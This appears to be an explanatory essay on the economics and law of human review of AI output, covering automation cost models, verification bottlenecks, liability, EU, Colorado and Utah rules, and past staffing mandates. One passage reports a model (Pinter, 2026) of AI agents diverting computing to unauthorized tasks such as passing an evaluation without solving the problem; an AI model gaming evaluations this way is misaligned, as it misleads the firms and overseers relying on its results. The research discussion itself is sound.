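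Some tasks remain hard to automate even when an industry group shares a system. At that level, software could take over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, which is almost all of their visual work, and nearly all of that would be fully automated. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks, each involving more than 250 categories. Software could take over less than half of that time, and only through partial automation. This suggests that the cost of eliminating the last errors is most likely to keep people doing specialized work that has many possible answers and relatively few workers, where even a shared system would save little.

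For most human checkpoints, the results for shared systems are probably the better guide. A firm that wants a machine to check invoices or code can rent a language model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which spread the development costs across all their customers. Svanberg and colleagues also note that language models carry over from one setting to another better than vision models, although firms may still have to teach them about particular products. That customization costs money, but much less than building a system from scratch.

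### Costs at a single date

The model also holds wages and the prices of data and computing fixed, except that it allows for computing to get cheaper over each system's five-year life. Its figure for engineering costs comes from an older IBM forecasting project, adjusted to 2024 dollars. The largest image model in the experiments had 88 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers acknowledge that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" at reasonable levels of complexity.

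In the illustration, removing the last errors cost $6.5 million more than partial automation and saved $2.5 million. If that extra cost fell by 22% a year, the rate Svanberg and colleagues assume for computing, full automation would become cheaper than partial automation after four years. Data and engineering may not get cheaper that fast. In their simulations, half of the visual work becomes worth automating by 2026 if a system's total cost falls 50% a year, but the share is still below half in 2042 if the cost falls 10% a year.

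Brookings observes that almost all progress in AI can be described as a fall in cost, since nearly any level of performance is available at some price. So even if the cost of better performance rises steeply at one date, rapid automation can still follow later. People would stay in the loop permanently only if the cost of removing the last errors stopped falling before it reached the wages of the people who handle them, and nothing in the model implies that it would.

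AI agents show a similar gap between good and near-perfect performance. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete on half of its attempts, with length defined as the time the task takes a human. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that unsupervised work requires much higher reliability. It cites an analysis in which a system's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. On that assumption, a system that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

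But those nine minutes double whenever the ten hours do. After six doublings, the system would be 99% reliable on tasks of more than nine hours. That would take three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Margondai and colleagues cite, or less if progress sped up in 2024, as they say it may have. This extrapolation is rough, because the rarest failures may not follow the same curve, but a wide gap in reliability could close within a few years.

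### Judgment as a reason to keep people

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb offer a reason for people to stay in the loop that would hold even if machines made no errors. They distinguish prediction, such as working out what is wrong with a patient and how a treatment is likely to go, from judgment, such as weighing the risks and side effects against what the patient cares about. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) treats prediction and judgment as complements, like printers and ink. Cheap machine prediction makes human prediction less valuable, but it also leads people to make more predictions, each of which requires judgment.

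Suppose a fall in the price of prediction lets a clinic assess three times as many patients. If each patient still needs a ten-minute conversation about risks, the clinic needs three times as many hours of judgment, and may have to pay more for each hour. This happens only if people have to judge each case individually. A lender can decide once how many good applicants it will turn away to avoid one default, and software can then apply that decision to a million applications. More predictions then create hardly any extra work for people.

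The three economists are more guarded in their later work. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that cognitive tools replace skill in carrying out work but "may or may not be complements to judgment", depending on the tool. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) compares AI to an island of millions of geniuses who are expert in everything a computer can be used for and work for modest wages. Such geniuses could presumably exercise judgment too, and one reply to the 2016 argument is that machines are already learning to do so.

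### Whether the leftover work is checking

Even where people keep part of a task, they may not be checking the machine. In the entropy model, the machine narrows the options and a person picks among those that remain. Nobody checks whether the machine wrongly ruled something out. If it removes the correct species from the zoologist's list, the zoologist can work carefully and still get the answer wrong.

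Firms can also divide the work by case. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* summarizes research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who find that the best policy is to let the machine decide when it is confident and send uncertain cases to people. Once a firm does this, showing people the machine's predictions adds little, partly because people make less effort when they see a confident one. The policy saves labor, but no person reviews the confident cases, including those the machine gets wrong, which are the mistakes a reviewer would be there to catch.

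A fully automated task can also justify paying a reviewer. In the model, a task is fully automated once the machine makes no more mistakes than a typical worker. Suppose that means errors in 3% of cases, a missed error costs $200, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. Review then saves $3.60 per case and costs $1.50, so the keep-or-drop rule favors keeping the reviewer. The model leaves this out because it has no term for the loss an error causes, so a mislabeled photograph and a missed tumor would count the same if workers got both wrong equally often.

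Evidence about jobs does not yet show how much of the remaining work will be checking. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that people working with AI should move toward specifying what they want and verifying the result, but find little sign of this shift so far in labor-market data.

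## The view that checking becomes scarce and is skipped

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini and colleagues, centers on the possibility that as machines take over more work, checking that work becomes more valuable even while firms buy less checking. An output is worth little to a firm until someone knows whether it is right, so when machines can produce outputs for almost nothing, the people able to judge them become the scarce input. Those people work at human speed and take years to train. Catalini and colleagues expect that many firms will be unable to afford enough checking and will use the output without it, which they call unverified deployment.

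### Two cost curves

The model assigns two costs to every task. The first is the cost of getting a machine to do it:

cost to automate = task entropy / (computing × knowledge)

Entropy again measures uncertainty, but here it loosely means how many things someone would have to measure to get the task right. It is low for reading an invoice and high for planning a company's strategy. Knowledge includes public material, such as scientific papers, and private material, such as a firm's records of unusual cases. Doubling the available computing halves the cost of automating every task.

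The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the true outcome. It can be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a start-up investment. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. The formula does not include computing, so checking costs as much as before when machines get cheaper.

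In the keep-or-drop rule, a check costs the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time spent on the case. Catalini and colleagues instead multiply the wage by the feedback delay, because they count the whole period in which the reviewer is accountable for an undiscovered error. Their formula suits an investor who must stand behind a decision for ten years better than it suits ordinary review. It has no term for reading time, so a 200-page report counts as cheap to verify if its accuracy will become clear tomorrow.

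Hiring more experienced reviewers may not reduce the cost of checking either. If one reviewer has four times the experience of another and works four times as fast, but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease" and expect it to affect the most specialized work.

### Two tests and four zones

A firm automates a task if the cost to automate is below the wage. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for a check. Each test can come out either way, so there are four zones:

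| Zone | Is a machine cheaper than a worker? | Is a check within budget? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Reading the total off an invoice, which the supplier will dispute if the payment is short |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A homework tutor whose effect on a child's learning takes years to show |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fixing a leak under an old sink, where running the tap shows whether it worked |
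| Pure tacit | No | No | Advising a family on which child should take over its business |

The tutor example is adapted from Catalini and colleagues, who imagine software that keeps students satisfied by giving them answers. The other examples are illustrative. The tutor's zone is dangerous because a firm profits from automating a task once it passes the first test, even if it fails the second.

An example shows how tasks move between zones. Suppose machines are at first cheap enough to use for 30% of tasks, and firms can afford to check half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. In the simplified version of the model, doubling computing doubles the share of tasks worth automating, up to 100%. Halving reviewers' experience doubles the cost of every check, which halves the share of tasks firms can afford to check if feedback delays are evenly spread.

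| Stage | Tasks worth automating | Automated, check affordable | Automated, check too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Computing doubles | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Computing doubles again | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Experience then halves | 100% | 25% | 75% |

More computing increases the amount of unchecked work, but firms can still afford to check half of what they automate until experience declines. The argument that checking will fall behind therefore holds only if expertise decays or if errors take longer to appear in the harder tasks that machines take on later.

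### Losing the reviewer without gaining a machine check

On this view, unlike the price view, a firm can drop a reviewer even when no machine can do the checking, because the check costs more than the firm will pay.

Higher wages alone can lead a firm to skip checking, because the wage affects both whether the firm automates a task and whether it has a person check the machine's work. Suppose a machine can do a task for $25, a human check costs two thirds of what a worker would earn for the task, and the firm will spend up to $18 on a check. If the worker would earn less than $25, the worker keeps the task. Between $25 and $27, the machine does the task and a person checks it. Above $27, the check would cost more than $18, so the firm uses the machine without a check.

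Firms might have fewer reviewers where wages are high because they skip checks or because machines do the checking. A researcher would need to know which is happening to tell the two views apart. The difference matters for safety because a firm that switches to an equally good machine check still catches as many errors as before.

### Why the arrangement may not last

Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable" because they think automation destroys the expertise that checking requires. In their model, experience grows with time spent on routine work or deliberate practice and fades at a constant rate. In the long run,

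experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) / rate of fading

If automation cuts routine work from 40% of people's time to 20% and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. If experience fades by 10% a year, the first half of this decline takes about seven years. In the meantime, a firm that has stopped hiring juniors still has its senior reviewers and spends less on payroll.

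The formula leaves out anything people learn by checking. If juniors can become experts by reviewing machine work, the loss of routine tasks matters much less. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career ladder for call centers in which newcomers practice by supervising and correcting AI and move up through jobs such as quality evaluator and designer of AI conversations. It is unclear whether firms would pay for such ladders or just hire fewer juniors.

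Other models give less reason for optimism. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) assumes that novices learn only by producing things together with experts, so some loss of training is hard to avoid once machines do the novices' share of the work. In *The Capability Transfer* (2026), juniors become experts only through work too hard for the firm's codified knowledge to cover. The firm has to let them do this work without help, hold them answerable for it and accept lower quality in the meantime. Under those conditions, the firm can easily postpone the expense of training future reviewers.

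Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a remedy, comparing it to flight simulators. In the example above, people would have to spend 20% of their time on it to maintain their experience, and that time would produce nothing to sell. Catalini and colleagues also concede that simulation cannot take people beyond existing knowledge, since a machine could automate any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

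Senior reviewers help to train their own replacements. Each time a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI, the next model gets another example to learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Lawyers as a group might gain by withholding their corrections, but a lawyer who refuses the work loses the fee to someone else. Suppose a correction earns one lawyer $300 and reduces the future income of 10,000 lawyers by $1,000 in total. The lawyer who makes it still gains, because their own share of the loss is ten cents.

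This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that checking stays expensive. If corrections can teach a machine to draft contracts, they may also teach one to check contracts, and then the price view would apply. Catalini and colleagues urge firms to collect records of failures and near misses to make checking cheaper, but their formula for the cost to verify has no term for such records.

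### When others bear the harm

A firm may also decline to pay for checks because other people bear part of the cost of its errors. In the original example of the keep-or-drop rule, the $30 reviewer cost $1.50 per case and prevented $2.40 of losses. If customers bear half of those losses, checking saves the firm only $1.20 per case. By dropping the reviewer, the firm gains 30 cents per case and its customers lose $1.20. Deploying without checks is then rational for the firm, even though the firm and its customers together are worse off.

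Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that a decision imposes on others), because the faulty output looks sound at first. They measure it as

amount of machine work × share unchecked × share that departs from what people intended

If agents carry out a million tasks, people leave 40% of them unchecked, and 5% of the unchecked results differ from what people intended, then 20,000 faulty results get through. With ten times as many tasks and the same percentages, 200,000 get through.

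One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. Another, Zillow Offers, fits the argument less well. This home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued houses, but Zillow itself bore the risk of such errors. The case suggests that a firm can also check too little by mistake.

More checking would not necessarily make society better off, however. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing from useful work to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agents value both their firm's profit and their score on the unauthorized task, and diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. When every firm spends more on verification, agents do more useful work, firms want more labor and wages rise. Useful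 AI work then becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. Pinter finds that welfare can rise if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

### What is true by definition

In this model, a task is easy to automate when someone can measure success at it, however much skill the task takes. Wu (2026) summarizes the idea in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*: "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized."

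Once a check has a measurable standard, as when software automatically tests code, Catalini and colleagues count it too as execution, which machines can do. They limit human verification to what nobody can yet measure.

Part of the claim that people remain the bottleneck is therefore true by definition. If a bank replaces 99 of its 100 invoice reviewers with software that matches bills to purchase orders, the work of those 99 counts as execution in the model, and human verification is still a bottleneck because one reviewer remains. This means a successful machine check can't count as evidence against the claim. The formulas also build in much of the gap between the two costs, because computing lowers only the cost to automate. An extension allows for cheap checks by AI, but with a penalty for blind spots that the checker shares with the system it checks.

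Researchers can test how much checking resists measurement, and for how long. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says the boundary of what can be measured keeps moving. He says software changed first because it has fast feedback and many automated tests, and he sees legal due diligence, financial modeling and medical triage as similarly vulnerable. He thinks frontier research, politics and work that shapes what people care about will resist measurement for longer. But he also expects machines to match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade. If he is right, much of the human bottleneck is temporary, and the disagreement with the price view is mainly about what firms do before good machine checks arrive.

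*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a different reason why people might remain necessary. Even if software could check every output perfectly, someone would still have to specify what they wanted, and the effort this takes grows with the amount of new work. For example, a company can use tests to check that a payroll program works, but it still has to decide which program it needs. People could therefore remain necessary even if nobody reviews the output.

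### Which predictions have data

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is theoretical, and its strongest supporting data concern junior jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was largest where people mainly use AI to automate work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists people. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) attributes the widening employment gap mainly to lower hiring.

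Economists still disagree about AI's effect on junior jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites an October 2026 article by Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker for Germany's Institute for Employment Research, whose title is an all-clear "with reservations" for career starters. Even a large fall in junior hiring would show only that fewer people are starting to train, and any shortage of capable reviewers would appear years later.

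Research on robotic surgery comes closer to showing the predicted loss of training. Beane (2019), which Catalini and colleagues also cite, found that surgical robots kept trainees from learning enough through approved methods, so the trainees had to pick up essential skills unofficially.

Some evidence also suggests that people check less when checking takes more effort. In studies reviewed in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, participants engaged more closely with AI output when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. This matches the second test, but the evidence is about individuals rather than firms. Nearly all the evidence on oversight in that review also predates agents that work on long tasks.

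The evidence about firms is less direct. Google's DORA reports, which survey software development, associate greater use of AI with less stable software delivery, even though developers feel more productive. Unchecked code could explain this, but the reports do not separate its effect from the other changes that come with adopting AI. The first popular AI products were chatbots and image generators, whose output users can judge in seconds. That fits the model too, although these products may have come first because they were the easiest to build.

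Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sample machine work once there is too much to review in full. Anthropic's staff already do something similar with agent transcripts, but machines screen those first, so this is not a clear case of unverified deployment. Better evidence would be a firm that stopped checking some kind of output because of the cost, even though it had no adequate machine check.

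### Who sets the budget

The core model takes the wage and the verification budget as given. This makes the model hard to test, because a defender could say that any abandoned check exceeded the budget. It also leaves out how the labor market would respond. If reviewers became scarce and their pay rose, more people might train for the job, which would limit the shortage.

Catalini and colleagues answer the first objection by extending the model so that a firm chooses its checking budget to minimize the sum of what it spends on checks and what it must pay for harm. The budget rises with the firm's liability, and a firm that pays for none of the harm spends as little on checking as it can. The budget also rises with the number of agents the firm uses, since more agents expose it to more losses, and falls as agents become more reliable at doing what people intend.

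They therefore expect firms in health care, finance and defense to keep hiring expert reviewers, because errors there are expensive for the firm. They also think the best reviewers may end up at a few companies wealthy enough to guarantee the results of machine work. Firms whose errors do small amounts of harm to many people would mostly not have expert reviewers.

MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, recommends tools that monitor outputs and "bringing humans back into the loop when needed". That would require trained people, and a firm that does not pay for its errors has little reason to keep them available. Of two lenders with the same software and wages, one might therefore keep its reviewers because a court would make it pay for wrongly refusing a loan, while the other might drop them because the applicant bears the loss.

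## The view that law and liability decide, whatever the cost

The law may require a human reviewer even after the review no longer pays for itself. A doctor who signs a bad prescription can lose a license or pay damages, and software can do neither. Lawmakers who want someone to answer for a decision can require a person to make it, or at least to be able to overturn it. People who hold this view expect human checkpoints wherever the law requires them, whether wages are high or low.

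Liability, unlike a mandate, leaves the
decision to the firm. It makes the firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on its customers, which raises L, the loss from a missed error in the keep-or-drop rule. The firm still compares costs, and will drop the reviewer once a machine check is good enough. A mandate requires the reviewer regardless of cost, so only a mandate can keep the reviewer in place once dropping them would save the firm money.

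### What a mandate adds to the calculation

A firm that ignores a mandate risks a penalty. If it cares only about money, it keeps the reviewer when

w × t < p × d × L + q × F

where q is the chance, per case, that a regulator discovers the missing review and F is the penalty. As before, w is the wage, t the time per case, p the error rate and d the detection rate. In an earlier example, a reviewer working after a machine check that caught 95% of errors saved the firm 12 cents a case and cost $1.50. Suppose the regulator discovers one missing review in 10,000 and fines the firm $20,000 for it. The expected penalty is $2 a case, and the reviewer stays. If the regulator discovers only one in 100,000, the expected penalty is 20 cents, and the reviewer goes. Many firms obey the law without doing this sum, but for those that do, a mandate is only as strong as its enforcement.

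The penalty term does not contain d, so a firm avoids the fine by having a reviewer, even one who catches nothing. If the $30-an-hour reviewer clicks "approve" after six seconds, the check costs five cents instead of $1.50, and the firm loses at most 12 cents from errors that a proper review would have caught. A simple mandate therefore gives the firm a reason to employ a reviewer but not to give the reviewer time to work.

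Liability can also fail to produce careful checking when users overestimate an algorithm's accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make an algorithm and a user who chooses how hard to think about each case. If users know how accurate the algorithm is, making them pay for all the harm leads to the right amount of accuracy and effort. The manufacturer has a reason to make the algorithm accurate because users will pay less for a tool that exposes them to claims. But users who overestimate its accuracy make too little effort even when they are liable for all the harm. Shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can then help.

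### What European law requires

The EU AI Act imposes its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

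Most of this describes a switch rather than a gate, in the sense introduced earlier. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. For other systems, the Act sets no staffing level. It requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so one person could be responsible for thousands of cases.

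Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. She complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply, how authorities will enforce the duty or who the overseer should be. She writes that many companies give the role to someone they already had. Some are senior employees who lost their jobs during the AI boom and now supervise the software as contractors, often at a higher rate. If she is right, a mandate that requires competence can make review more expensive just as machine checks get cheaper.

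Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

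Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, firms have an incentive to add an employee who glances at the output. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 that this would not work, because the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A loan officer who gets involved afterward therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

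### Colorado asks employers for evidence

A Colorado law due to take effect on January 1, 2027 covers automated systems that influence decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The state's attorney general adopted rules for it on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that the state will presume software materially influenced a hiring decision if it scored or ranked the applicant and the employer looked at the result before or while deciding. The law's duties then apply unless the employer rebuts the presumption.

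To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided analyzed substantial information besides the software's output, and had enough time, expertise in the subject and the authority to conduct their own review. It helps if the employer has sometimes decided against the software. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list cannot.

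If the presumption stands, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review. The employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and the rules forbid using AI to assist in it. The falling price of machine checks does not affect these reviews, because a machine check cannot legally replace a human one.

How much human work a right to appeal protects depends on how many people appeal. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 2% of them ask for a review, and each review takes an hour. The reviews would take 200 hours, while spending three minutes on each of the 10,000 applications would take 500. A right to appeal can therefore replace a routine human check with fewer, more careful reviews.

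According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), "meaningful human review" under the statute means that the reviewer must consider primary evidence, have training and access to information about the system, be able to override the decision and not default to the software's output. But firms owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so cost still affects whether they must provide it.

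The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) listed seven factors for judging whether a review is reasonable, including its marginal cost, the size of the firm, the supply of qualified reviewers, and the severity and reversibility of the harm. The firm would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. If the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless the firm could show that it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. In one example, this presumption applied to a tenant whose lease a property company declined to renew. The draft therefore gives cost less weight as the harm increases, but still considers it.

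The state cannot currently punish anyone under the law. The AI company xAI sued over an earlier version, and the National Law Review reports that xAI and the attorney general jointly asked a federal court to suspend enforcement, which it did in April 2026. According to Staney, the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and firms will have 60 days to correct violations. In the formula above, q is now zero and may stay low.

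The cost of compliance is also uncertain. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of that cost. He asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations.

### When a human reviewer is an alternative to other duties

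California's rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's, reward firms for keeping a reviewer. They apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement means a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A business with such a reviewer does not have to notify people about the software, explain how it reached its results or offer an opt-out or a human appeal.

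Such a firm can therefore choose between paying reviewers and paying for these other duties. If notices, explanations and appeals would cost 80 cents a case, a reviewer who costs $1.50 a case is worth keeping if the errors they catch would have cost the firm more than 70 cents. If software vendors can handle the other duties for ten cents, the reviewer must prevent more than $1.40 of losses. The decision still depends on price, but on the price of compliance software as well as that of a machine check.

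### A schedule for removing the physician

Utah has written a gradual reduction in physician review into the rules for an AI prescriber. Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional, but in October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

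For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. After that, the prescription goes out before the physician sees it, so a review can correct a mistake but not prevent it. Once physicians review only a sample, they will never see most of the decisions.

If physicians reviewed the first 100 cases and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians catch every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne treatments, especially since the AI can choose only from a short list of topical medicines. But 500 cases would be far too few for drugs that could kill a patient.

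Utah's pilot is hard to reconcile with the legal view. The law required a physician until a company offered a way to do without one, and the state then agreed to test it. Lawmakers and regulators also respond to costs and to how long patients wait for a doctor, so they can remove a legal duty for some of the same reasons that a firm would voluntarily drop a reviewer.

### Older staffing mandates

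The rules on AI are too new to show how long a mandate can keep someone in a job that a machine could do. Similar rules in transport and retail have a longer history, although some of the workers those rules protected were not there to check a machine.

Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives. Diesel engines had no fire, but a 1937 labor agreement kept firemen on most of them for about a quarter of a century. The unions argued that a second person in the cab kept a lookout and made trains safer. Railroads called the practice featherbedding and claimed that all their outdated work rules together cost them about $600 million a year. A presidential commission sided with the railroads on freight and yard trains in 1962, and a federal arbitration board allowed them to eliminate most of those jobs the following year.

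The argument over crew size then moved to the remaining crew members. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule requiring at least two crew members on most US trains, with some exceptions. Unions supported it, while the railroads said there was no evidence that trains with one crew member were less safe. Most large railroads already used two people under their labor agreements, so the rule's main cost to them was the money they could no longer try to save by using smaller crews.

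Airliners have lost one legally required crew member, the flight engineer, but kept another, the second pilot. After the Second World War, US regulators required a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems, on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In the 1960s they replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. The pilots' union still wanted a third person in the cockpit, which would make a two-person crew 50% larger. United Airlines flew Boeing 737s, designed for two pilots, with three until the early 1980s. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that new airliners could fly safely with two, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired their older planes.

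The second pilot has lasted longer. US rules require airlines to use at least two pilots regardless of workload, and pilots' unions strongly defend this minimum. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying without any pilots could save the industry about $35 billion a year, which gives some idea of the pressure on the rule. But European regulators studied having one pilot at the controls while the other rested, and concluded in 2025 that there was not yet sufficient evidence that this was as safe as the present arrangement.

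The two aviation rules suggest that wording affects how long a crew requirement lasts. Once the need for a flight engineer depended on workload, each improvement in automation weakened the case for having one. A fixed minimum stays in place until someone persuades the regulator to change it, against the opposition of the people whose jobs depend on it.

Fuel pumps are the least dangerous example, and the laws requiring attendants at them are among the longest-lasting. In the late 1940s a New Jersey station owner, Irving Reingold, let drivers fill their own tanks for 18.9 cents a gallon while his rivals charged 21.9. The rivals lobbied for a ban on self-service, and the state passed one in 1949, citing fire safety. Oregon followed in 1951. By the time Oregon lifted its ban in 2023, drivers in 48 other states had been pumping their own fuel for decades, so safety was no longer a convincing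 reason. Oregon still required stations in its more populous counties to keep attendants at half or more of their pumps, and New Jersey kept its ban.

An attendant adds only a few cents to the price of a gallon, and many New Jersey drivers like having one. The cost is too small for most voters to care about, while station owners and attendants have had good reasons to defend the ban on self-service. The same pattern favors mandates for human review of AI decisions when an organized group defends them. Physicians have a powerful profession to defend the requirement for their signature, but clerks who review loan applications or résumés seldom have a comparable organization, and their employers would save money if the review requirement were repealed.

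These examples show that a mandate can outlast the economic case for a job by decades, but not how often this happens, because mandates that lawmakers repealed quickly and quietly are easy to forget.

### Whether people can do the oversight the law requires

The main objection to relying on mandates is that the people they keep in place may be unable to do what the law expects. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. They often follow bad advice and override good advice.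 Margondai and colleagues likewise find that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An official who promises human oversight can more easily introduce a flawed algorithm, and the agency and vendor can then blame the front-line employee for the algorithm's mistakes. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

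This objection doesn't contradict the factual part of the legal view, since a mandate can still keep the reviewer employed. Green disputes that the mandate gives the public much protection.

Supporters of mandates can reply that many of the policies in his survey required too little. A reviewer with 90 seconds per case, no access to the underlying documents and a manager who dislikes overrides would probably fail under any system. Colorado's adopted rules address at least the first two problems by calling for evidence that reviewers have enough time and independent information. The August draft would also have addressed the third by protecting reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. Firms would have had to record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer could see and the reasons for the decision.

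This answers only part of the objection. Good review requires time, authority and documents, but a reviewer can have all three and still miss most errors. Green's proposal is stricter because it would require the agency to have evidence that the oversight works. None of the conditions in Colorado's rules requires an employer to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### Complying in form only

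Colorado's list of evidence also shows how hard it is to write a rule that firms cannot satisfy superficially. An employer can reject a few recommendations at random to show that it sometimes departs from the software's advice, or keep a file open for ten minutes to produce a convincing timestamp. Neither would catch more errors, and an investigator might not be able to tell from the records alone whether anyone had properly reviewed the recommendations.

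Some limited reviews may be lawful. In another example from the Colorado draft, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The human reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and does not have to examine the underlying evidence. Such a review can catch a software malfunction but not a badly chosen threshold.

Reviewers may also use AI to do their work without telling anyone. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade responses for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An employer trying to obey Colorado's ban on AI assistance would face the same problem with its reviewers, particularly if it gave them more cases than they could read.

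Staney doubts that recruiters have the time the rules require. He writes that employers bought ranking software to get through applications faster, and that in 20 years in the industry he cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided. He also cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Among those using several AI systems, 59% said delegating to and managing them had become a meaningful part of their work, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. Colorado's rules could give recruiters more time if employers respond by hiring more of them or giving each one fewer applications, but employers could instead just add a form to fill in.

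Vendors can also redesign a product so that it falls outside the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize, organize, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. A vendor might replace an applicant's score of 42 out of 100 with a paragraph mostly about their weaknesses. The recruiter would probably reach the same decision, but the employer could argue that the software had only summarized the file.

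### Moving the work elsewhere

Firms can also avoid a mandate by leaving the place where it applies. How easily they can leave depends on what determines where the rule applies. Crewing rules for merchant ships depend largely on where the ship is registered, so an owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia and hire a cheaper crew than many other countries would allow. A rule requiring human inspectors in factories would bind only local factories, so importers could undercut them with goods that no person had inspected.

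Rules about decisions are harder to avoid because they usually apply based on where the affected person is. The EU AI Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. Similarly, a Texas lender cannot avoid Colorado's law by moving its servers. It would have to stop lending to people in Colorado. But neither Article 14 of the Act nor the Colorado draft specifies where the reviewer must work, so firms can keep human review and move the job to a country with lower wages.

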